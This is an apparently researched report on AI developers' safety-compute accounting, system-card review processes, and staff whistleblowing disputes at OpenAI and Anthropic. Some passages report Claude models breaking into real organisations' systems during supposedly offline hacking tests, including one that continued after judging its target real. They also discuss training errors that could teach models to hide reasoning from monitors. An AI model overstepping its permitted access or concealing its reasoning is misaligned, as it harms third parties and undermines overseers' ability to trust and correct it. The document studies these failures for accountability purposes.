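OpenAI's 2026 figure measures how much compute the company moved toward safety work, not its total safety compute. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources toward safety after the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI puts the amount moved at 5–10% of its compute.

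Without a starting level, readers can't tell from that increase what share of compute safety now has. It would be 7–12% if safety had 2% beforehand, but 20–25% if OpenAI counted broadly and started from 15%. Readers would also need to know which work received the compute and for how long.

Any fixed transfer also becomes a smaller share of the total as the company's compute grows, unless the company reserves a share of future chips too. This happened to the 2023 pledge. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, a rough guide to its compute, rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

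That summer OpenAI also published a 20% figure that is easy to mistake for its 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that this figure is the extra compute used by the company's new monitoring. *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, explains that the 20% is on top of the compute used for the monitored inference (running an already trained model), and that it varies a lot with the workload. Detectors that use little compute scan the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for a closer look.

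The Spanish article says that OpenAI was not devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but its headline refers to AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to the problem.

The same safety compute is always a larger percentage when counted as an overhead than as a share of the total. In the ledger, the classifiers' 60 hours are an 11% overhead on the 540 hours of serving they monitor, but 10% of all serving and 6% of all compute. If OpenAI's monitored inference took 300 of every 1,000 chip-hours, a 20% overhead would add 60 chip-hours.

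Monitoring has since spread. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. This is probably good for safety, but if a company counts monitoring as safety work, the safety work it reports will grow as customers and staff use the models more, even if it does no more alignment research than before.

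### Counting people

Anthropic announced a shift in staff on 30 November. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams responsible for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January, partly to make time for these changes.

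Staff numbers capture safety work that compute figures miss, since a good safety researcher may need few chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes researchers' time among its proposed measures for tracking how AI changes AI research.

But "more than 100" also describes a change without giving a baseline. Adding 100 people would triple a safety staff of 50 but increase a staff of 500 by a fifth. The definition of safety work also matters, because a security engineer who protects the company's trade secrets counts the same as someone studying whether a model is deceptive. And if the engineers returned to their old teams when training began in January, the announcement would still be accurate, even though they no longer worked on safety.

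### Dean and Larsen's proposal

In November, the researchers Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen offered a more systematic method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). The method is meant to let outsiders verify that a developer has slowed its work on more capable models and put the chips to other uses. It would also work for reporting safety compute.

Each company would first log every workload in a database. Each entry would record the chip-hours, chip type and time window, and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets, and those for inference would include the model and the amount of text it processed. The database would link jobs to one another so that an auditor could trace an experiment to the AI agent that launched it.

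The company would then convert all chips to a common unit and sort the workloads using AI and human judgement. Compute would count as "capabilities" if it had any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improved safety. This is stricter than the rule Soni reports for Anthropic, which favours capability only in a tie. A project that was four parts safety to one part capability would probably count as safety under Anthropic's rule and as capabilities under Dean and Larsen's, so Anthropic's 6% might shrink under the stricter rule.

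Idle chips have their own category, so a company could no longer report as research any compute that it had set aside but never used.

In the authors' invented example, the finished breakdown looks like this:

| Category | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
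| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Readers can calculate several safety shares from this table, so the company no longer has to choose one definition for them. The other research is 4% of all compute and about 6% of research compute, and adding the classifiers gives 8% of all compute. Refusal training would still be hard to classify, because someone has to decide whether it makes the model more capable.

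Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that a third-party auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure. They want the company to release it through a channel with penalties for misreporting, at first the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later financial disclosures or direct regulation.

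### How large the errors could be

According to the paper, its basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that had promised to slow down would have a strong incentive to cheat. It argues that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive.

Whether a 6% error is small depends on what the reader wants to measure. In their illustration of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, a drop too large for an error of six percentage points to hide. But the other research in the example is only 4% of compute, which is less than the error itself. The method could therefore confirm that a developer had slowed down and still be useless for checking a small safety pledge. If 6% instead means a proportion of each figure, the 4% could be off by only about a quarter of a point.

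The misclassification they worry about most is research that improves capabilities but appears in the accounts as something else. They concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work and that many edge cases exist. They also worry about compute outside the company's own logs. They write that both problems can arise without explicit deception, as teams learn which labels make the numbers look good.

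One way to avoid having to decide which experiments are for safety is to forbid them all. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary pause that governments could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Inspectors would have much less to classify, but the rule would stop safety experiments too.

### Honest mistakes

Most of these checks work whether the error is deliberate or accidental. A wrong conversion ratio is visible once the company publishes it. An auditor would find a missing cluster by comparing the logs with the cloud companies' bills.

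The random sample also helps, though less than it might seem. If capabilities research made up 10% of the compute under the non-capabilities label, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one capabilities project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). At 2%, the chance falls to about 45%. Someone also has to recognise the mistake from the project's description, and a team that sincerely believes its project is safety work will describe it that way.

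The sample would also miss safety work filed under capabilities, because it covers only projects that the company has labelled as non-capabilities. This restriction makes sense for policing a slowdown, where a company has an incentive to understate its capabilities research. To get an accurate figure for safety spending, the auditor should sample projects from both categories.

The proposal may do the most to reduce honest errors before any audit begins. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who could face penalties for a false disclosure would want to be very sure of it, and would check the numbers themselves. A careless company would then find many of its own mistakes. It would be less likely to find a mistake that everyone at the company shared, such as the belief that refusal training obviously counts as alignment research, and would need an auditor willing to dispute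 its definitions to catch it.

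## How safety reports are written and checked inside a company

Most of what outsiders know about a model's risks comes from its system card. A long card draws on the work of many teams, and most people who work on it have to trust what the previous team gave them. An error made early can therefore reach the public without anyone having a reason to question it.

### From test to publication

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, wants to know whether a model it plans to release could help criminals break into computer networks. Larkfield's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of 200 hacking tasks.

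Larkfield's testers run the tasks on 1 March, and the model solves 30 of them, or 15%. They note that a time limit cut off another 20 attempts, which they counted as failures. If the model had completed half of those with more time, it would have solved 40 out of 200, which is exactly the threshold. They also note that the contractor who built the test environment told them it had no internet connection, which nobody checked.

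Larkfield trains the model for three more weeks after testing it, so the released version differs from the tested one. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models, which a former member of its technical staff called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the tested versions were basically identical to the released ones. That may be true, but readers can't assess it unless the system card states which version each test used.

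Next, a writer rewrites the results for the public. At OpenAI, David Robinson led this work until autumn 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes his job as the link between the technical teams and the public documentation. Larkfield's writer reduces the testers' notes to "the model solved 15% of the tasks, below our 20% threshold". This is accurate for the 1 March version, but it omits the date and the time limit. She may have dozens of results to summarise and can't rerun any of them.

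The company then decides what the results mean under its safety framework. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying it. Larkfield's reviewers see the 15% figure and conclude that the model needs no extra safeguards. They would probably have asked for a longer test if they had known about the time limit.

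The executive who signs may see only the reviewers' conclusion. The board can sometimes hold a release. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But a committee can act only on concerns that reach it, and Larkfield's testers are four steps away from the board.

Caveats disappear quickly as a safety report passes from person to person. If each of five people keeps a given caveat nine times out of ten, it reaches the reader about 59% of the time (0.9^5).

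### How listed companies check their accounts

Investors have long had the same problem with company accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made companies listed on US stock exchanges responsible for how they produce their financial figures as well as for the figures themselves.

Disclosure controls are the procedures that get information, in full and on time, to the people responsible for a company's public filings. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each quarter that they have evaluated these controls. At Larkfield, a good disclosure control would have ensured that the executive saw the time limit along with the 15% figure.

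Separation of duties means that no single person can start, approve and record the same transaction. An employee who orders laptops can't also approve the payment and enter it in the books. Applied to safety reports, it would mean that the executive who wants to release a model isn't the one who tells the board that the reviewers have approved it.

Internal auditors are employees who check whether their colleagues follow the company's procedures. They usually report to a committee of the board, so that the managers they check can't suppress their findings. An internal auditor at Larkfield might pick the 15% figure at random, trace it back to the testers' logs, and try to open an outside website from the environment described as offline.

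A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls that creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will not be prevented or caught in time. The company must disclose the weakness even if the accounts are correct. If this rule applied to safety reports, Larkfield would have to disclose that nobody verified that its test environments were offline, even if all of them were.

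| Control | Closest counterpart in developers' published rules | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure controls | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, which reviewers read before a release | A named executive's regular certification that the reporting process works |
| Separation of duties | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews other teams' evidence | Independence, since OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and makes the decision |
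| Internal audit | Anthropic's 2024 promise of a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy | Routine tracing of published claims back to test records |
| Material weakness | Voluntary posts about incidents and errors | A duty to publish a weakness before it causes harm |

Some developers, such as Google, belong to listed companies and already have all four controls. But these controls cover the accounts and other required filings, so a company with excellent financial controls could still publish a false sentence in a system card. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of their internal governance practices, but doesn't prescribe controls like these.

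Financial controls often miss problems too. The accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found in 2012 that only a minority had reported the weakness beforehand. Safety reports are also harder to audit than financial accounts, because accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, while developers have no agreed standard for what counts as dangerous hacking ability. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield's model scored 15% without knowing whether the 200 tasks were the right ones.

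### GPT-4 approvals that the reviewers had not given

The best-known dispute about an internal safety report concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's own board met in the winter of 2022 to discuss three somewhat controversial additions to the model. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

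Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test to OpenAI's directors during a board meeting that lasted more than six hours. The directors learned of it only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

When the New York Times asked about the India test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman wrongly denied that it had used GPT-4. The company later corrected itself, saying further investigation had found that its search engine, Bing, did mix in results from an early version of the model. It added that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. The denial was easy to disprove from Microsoft's own records, so it looks more like carelessness than a planned lie, though outsiders can't rule out either.

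Toner has made the harshest claims about Altman's intent. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also accused him of "outright lying" to the board in some cases, but did not say whether the GPT-4 approvals were among them. She added that he could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident.

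Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded for OpenAI. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale of the events around Altman's dismissal in November 2023. WilmerHale had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. Taylor's response addressed why the directors fired Altman, but not whether Altman's statement about the approvals was true. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

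Hagey's account of the meeting leaves open what Altman believed. He may have known that two approvals were missing. He may have been told that all three were on track and turned "will be approved" into "has been approved". He may also have mistaken an informal conversation for a formal decision, which is easy to do when a review body is new. His messages from the days before the meeting could help show which explanation is right.

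Hagey describes a similar incident from 2023. According to documents that Sutskever sent to the board, Altman had told Murati that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did not need a safety board review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

All of these errors made it easier to release a product, which suggests that chance doesn't fully explain them. But Sutskever was building a case for removing Altman, so he had little reason to record mistakes that would have made a release harder. A complete list of what Altman told the board about safety reviews would be much better evidence than a few examples his critics selected.

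The board found out by chance in both of the 2022 cases, once when a director asked for documents and once when another director walked past a worried employee. A register of the safety board's decisions, open to every director, would have exposed the missing approvals regardless of what Altman believed.

### One week to test GPT-4o

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could handle speech and images as well as text. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the team completed them in a single week. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

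A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that the team had completed them, but on a tight schedule, and that the company was rethinking its approach. The two sides agree on most of the facts, though they disagree about whether a process counts as complete if staff ran every test but had little time to question the results.

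The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that testers of an OpenAI model had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. According to the newspaper's sources, the first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe to release. A later analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and get them to do dangerous or illegal things.

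OpenAI had published the system card in August, almost three months after launching GPT-4o. The card rated the model a "medium" risk for persuasion, the highest level at which OpenAI's framework then allowed a release. That rating conflicts with the newspaper's account unless the company fixed the model, changed the method or revised the analysis before August. The card gave the final rating but no history of how staff had reached it.

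Time pressure mostly stops colleagues from checking each other's work, for example by rerunning an odd test or asking why some of the data is missing, and rarely leads anyone to invent a result. Staff still find time to recheck unwelcome results, so the errors that remain tend to favour release. When the launch date is fixed, raising a doubt also gets harder each day.

OpenAI could have avoided some of this by setting the release date after the tests. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to set it earlier, including partners, events and competitors. An easier fix would be to publish how many days testers had with the final model. Readers could then give less weight to results from short tests, and executives would have to consider how a very small number would look.

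### Anthropic's offline tests that were online

A report can also be wrong because nobody at the company knows the truth. In 2026 Anthropic tested its Claude models' hacking ability on simulated targets, and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false for some of the tests because of a configuration error involving Irregular, an outside testing firm that Anthropic used. In three incidents, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

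Nobody at Anthropic noticed for about three months that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic began to search its own records. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) explains that the search looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

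The evidence had been in Anthropic's own files, and staff found it within three days once they knew what to look for. Routine spot checks would probably have missed it, because the three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. Staff would have had to read about 15,400 runs to have an even chance of finding one.

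Someone could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment, which would have been far easier than searching for the consequences afterwards. Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have assumed that the other had made sure the tests were offline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". The company also said that it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible, which is the right approach if it wants to prevent a repeat, because its own name is on the system cards.

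The victims couldn't have corrected the mistake either. Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, and the company was still trying to reach the third when it published its post.

Anthropic revised its account twice over the following six weeks. In July it counted three incidents, and wrote that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the details. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that by September, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had identified four tests in which its models reached the open internet, all built by the same partner.

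The company's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told they were offline. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic详解7·30安全事件* (2026), the company wrote at the end of August that the incidents also raised two alignment problems. The models tended to explain away evidence that contradicted their existing beliefs, and to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

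Some of the evidence for the later view was available from the start. Hamit's July report notes that one model concluded that its target was probably real and continued anyway, while another reached the same conclusion and stopped. By August there was also a separate case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test. That model took unauthorised actions too, so a wrong setting couldn't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's first description was probably sincere, but it was also the more comfortable one, and companies under pressure to explain an incident quickly often start with the explanation that is easiest to accept.

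Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied mainly on a single safeguard, the test environment's own configuration. A listed company would call that a material weakness. It existed before the first break-in, and Anthropic might have found it in time if it had been required to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic has since added automated monitoring that can stop a test if a model appears to have internet access, and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

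### Errors that developers found in their own training

Developers have reported other, mostly less dramatic departures from their own safety practices. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the results may have understated its abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. This kind of compliance review is the closest thing to an internal audit that a developer has made public, although Anthropic was assessing its own compliance.

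Testing can expose a training error that changes how a model behaves. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that early versions of the model had been too willing to follow harmful instructions. The company traced part of the problem to a dataset that staff had accidentally left out of training.

Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. Many of them warn developers not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because it could learn to hide its reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed this reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of the reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already on sale. OpenAI reported the following month that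 it too had accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning.

These errors are more worrying than a late test because they can weaken the evidence in the safety report itself. A system card might describe a model's reasoning as free of deceptive plans when training has taught the model not to write such plans down. Neither company found clear evidence that this had happened, but people who bought the two Claude models before April had no way to know that it might have, and apparently neither did the staff who wrote the cards.

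The number of mistakes a developer publishes is a poor measure of how careful it is, because companies that report their own errors look worse than companies that never search for any. Readers learn more from how long each error lasted and whether a routine check or an accident exposed it.

### David Robinson's account

Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years, and explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which Robinson wrote that he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

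David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, argued that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" it needed as it hurried from one launch to the next. OpenAI releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson thinks this worked for chatbots but is too risky for AI agents that act on their own. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared AI development with aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. He said that AI companies don't have that infrastructure yet and that governments could make it an expectation.

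Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of helping the financial system grow without collapsing. This would help explain why developers' rules have so few of the controls that are routine in those industries, since the people who wrote the rules may not have worked with such controls.

Robinson's complaint is about care and culture, and a company can do too little about its risks even when it reports them accurately. Neither The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* nor Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports him claiming that the system cards were false. Thezvi, who names him as lead writer of the card for OpenAI's Astra model, considers that card full of warnings for anyone who reads it closely.

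OpenAI replied that it was ensuring its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The company had shelved a new version of Astra that week after the model failed internal safety tests, so in that case, at least, a bad result had reached someone who could stop a release. OpenAI didn't address Robinson's point about expertise in its reply. It also dismissed three safety researchers around the same time, for reasons they dispute, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes.

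Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was more receptive to Robinson's essay than the company was in its official statement. He called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices which had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. He also described Robinson as thoughtful and without fixed views about AI when he arrived, which makes it harder to dismiss the essay as the work of someone who had always opposed the company.

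Thezvi agrees with Robinson about the culture but thinks the methods of nuclear plants and airports wouldn't be enough for AI systems more capable than people. Robinson partly agrees. He regards alignment as a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, and wants new research into whether models will behave well when people aren't watching. Better controls could ensure that a system card matches the test results, but they can't make tests cover what researchers don't yet know how to measure.

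## What staff are told and what they may say

Safety commitments help developers attract and keep staff, who also help hold developers to them. Employees see the test logs and budgets behind a public claim, so they are often the first who could know that it is wrong.

A sizeable group of staff care about this. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers had signed, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

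Insiders may also see a problem long before it becomes public. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that their letter cites a New York Times account in which two employees warned executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August. They could hardly have known about the omission without the employees or the newspaper.

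### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company's value. Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to own it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, grants an engineer 400 shares that vest evenly over four years, and she leaves after three. Normally she keeps 300 shares and loses the other 100.

A non-disparagement clause bars the signer from criticising the company, even truthfully. Employers often ask a departing employee to sign one in return for severance pay, extra money that the employee can turn down.

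OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement to keep equity they had already earned. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper put at probably millions of dollars. On these terms, Larkfield's engineer would have to stay silent to keep her 300 shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to forfeit equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

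The clause that forbade mentioning the agreement misled outsiders the most. A job applicant who asked former employees about OpenAI's safety work might hear nothing bad and conclude that they had no complaints, even if nobody at the company had said anything false.

Altman replied the day after the story, in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". OpenAI may well never have cancelled any equity, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the threat could have worked without being carried out.

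Piper published a second report on 22 May, with documents relevant to what OpenAI's leaders knew. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers for the holding company that managed the equity. These gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' stakes or stop them from selling. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter under which the recipient had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

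The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

### Whether the leaders could have missed it

A contract can contradict a company's public position without any executive intending it. Lawyers often start from a standard form and reuse it for years. Human resources staff fill in the names, and an executive signs it electronically along with dozens of other papers. The power to cancel equity may be in one document and the ban on criticism in another, so each looks fairly ordinary until someone reads them together. A chief executive could therefore be sincere in telling an interviewer that he welcomes criticism, even while his staff send out contracts that ban it for life.

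This is a plausible account of how OpenAI's terms arose, and it could also be true of Altman. His signature shows that he had the chance to read the holding company's papers, but executives sign many long documents on their lawyers' advice. His words "i should have" roughly amount to an admission that he was careless.

That explanation is much less convincing for Kwon, who had been OpenAI's general counsel. The sentence in his letter about keeping equity was short and clear, and a lawyer would have understood it at once. He acknowledged that his team had caught the problem about a month before Vox's first story and said the delay was his fault. By his account, people inside OpenAI knew about the clause for a month before most former employees heard it would not be used.

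OpenAI as a company cannot say it was unaware of what the clause did. Piper's documents included messages in which OpenAI staff gave departing employees seven days to sign, resisted requests for more time, and warned that not signing could affect their equity. The people handling departures were using the clause, so they knew its effect. OpenAI can claim at most that its chief executive did not know. The best way to test that claim would be to examine emails from departing staff to senior managers.

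### The SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about AI's risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. The lack of detail made the letter hard to assess, but one would expect it from people bound by such agreements.

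Whistleblowers from OpenAI then went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets. An SEC rule bars companies, including private ones, from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. According to the Washington Post, which published their letter in July, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward.

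OpenAI told the newspaper that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. But a policy doesn't cancel a contract, so an employee whose contract forbids a report that the policy permits can't be sure which one the company will apply.

Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, requested copies of the new agreements, and asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, though a low number wouldn't have proved much, because few people who want to report their employer ask its permission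 first.

The day before, Kwon had replied to the five senators who also asked about the 20% compute pledge. They had asked whether OpenAI would give up other ways of punishing critics, such as shutting them out of tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their equity. Someone barred from all of them would find their equity hard to sell. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, wouldn't do so whatever people had signed, and had updated its documents. These statements may all be true, but they don't answer the question about tender offers.

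The omission seems more likely to have come from assembling the reply out of approved sentences than from an attempt to conceal the policy and keep the threat alive. CNBC had reported in June that OpenAI was telling its staff that current and former employees would get equal treatment in future sales, so the company had a good answer available and didn't give it. Either way, the letter would have had much the same effect on a nervous former employee.

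### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. Around the start of July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that he had private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements they were not allowed to disclose.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same discussion that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, he said. He wrote that this routine use "conflicts with our mission" and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would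 not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns.

The explanation that the terms came from a standard template fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Non-disparagement terms are common in severance agreements, and no documents have emerged in which Anthropic staff threatened to take away pay someone had already earned. Anthropic also began correcting the contracts a month before Habryka's post, though this was two weeks after the Vox story, which gave every AI company a reason to check its own contracts.

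A former employee could easily miss the first correction, which was a comment on a forum, and anyone who wanted to criticise something other than safety was still bound by what they had signed. Someone who believed the company had exaggerated its safety spending would have had to guess whether that was a safety concern or a financial one. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader rule to its safety framework, under which no non-disparagement clause may stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

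### Three dismissals in October 2026

By 2026 the main dispute at OpenAI was over what current staff could tell outside researchers. Around 1 October the company dismissed Wang and two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

The best account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began searching for the source. Its investigators suspected that the three researchers had leaked information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an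 encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

METR had hired Greenblatt, an outsider, to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack, in an inquiry that OpenAI had agreed to. The three describe their dismissals as follows.

| Person | Relevant work at OpenAI | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | The person's answer |
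|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's inquiry | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The inquiry, and a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| Wang | Managing safety programs | Opening an executive's email | She opened it by mistake, through access she had asked OpenAI to remove, and reported it immediately |

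All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but doesn't describe it. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it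 had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. It told the Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the Journal that Wang's access to the executive's email was not in itself a problem. OpenAI may have objected to what she opened or did with it, but it hasn't said so.

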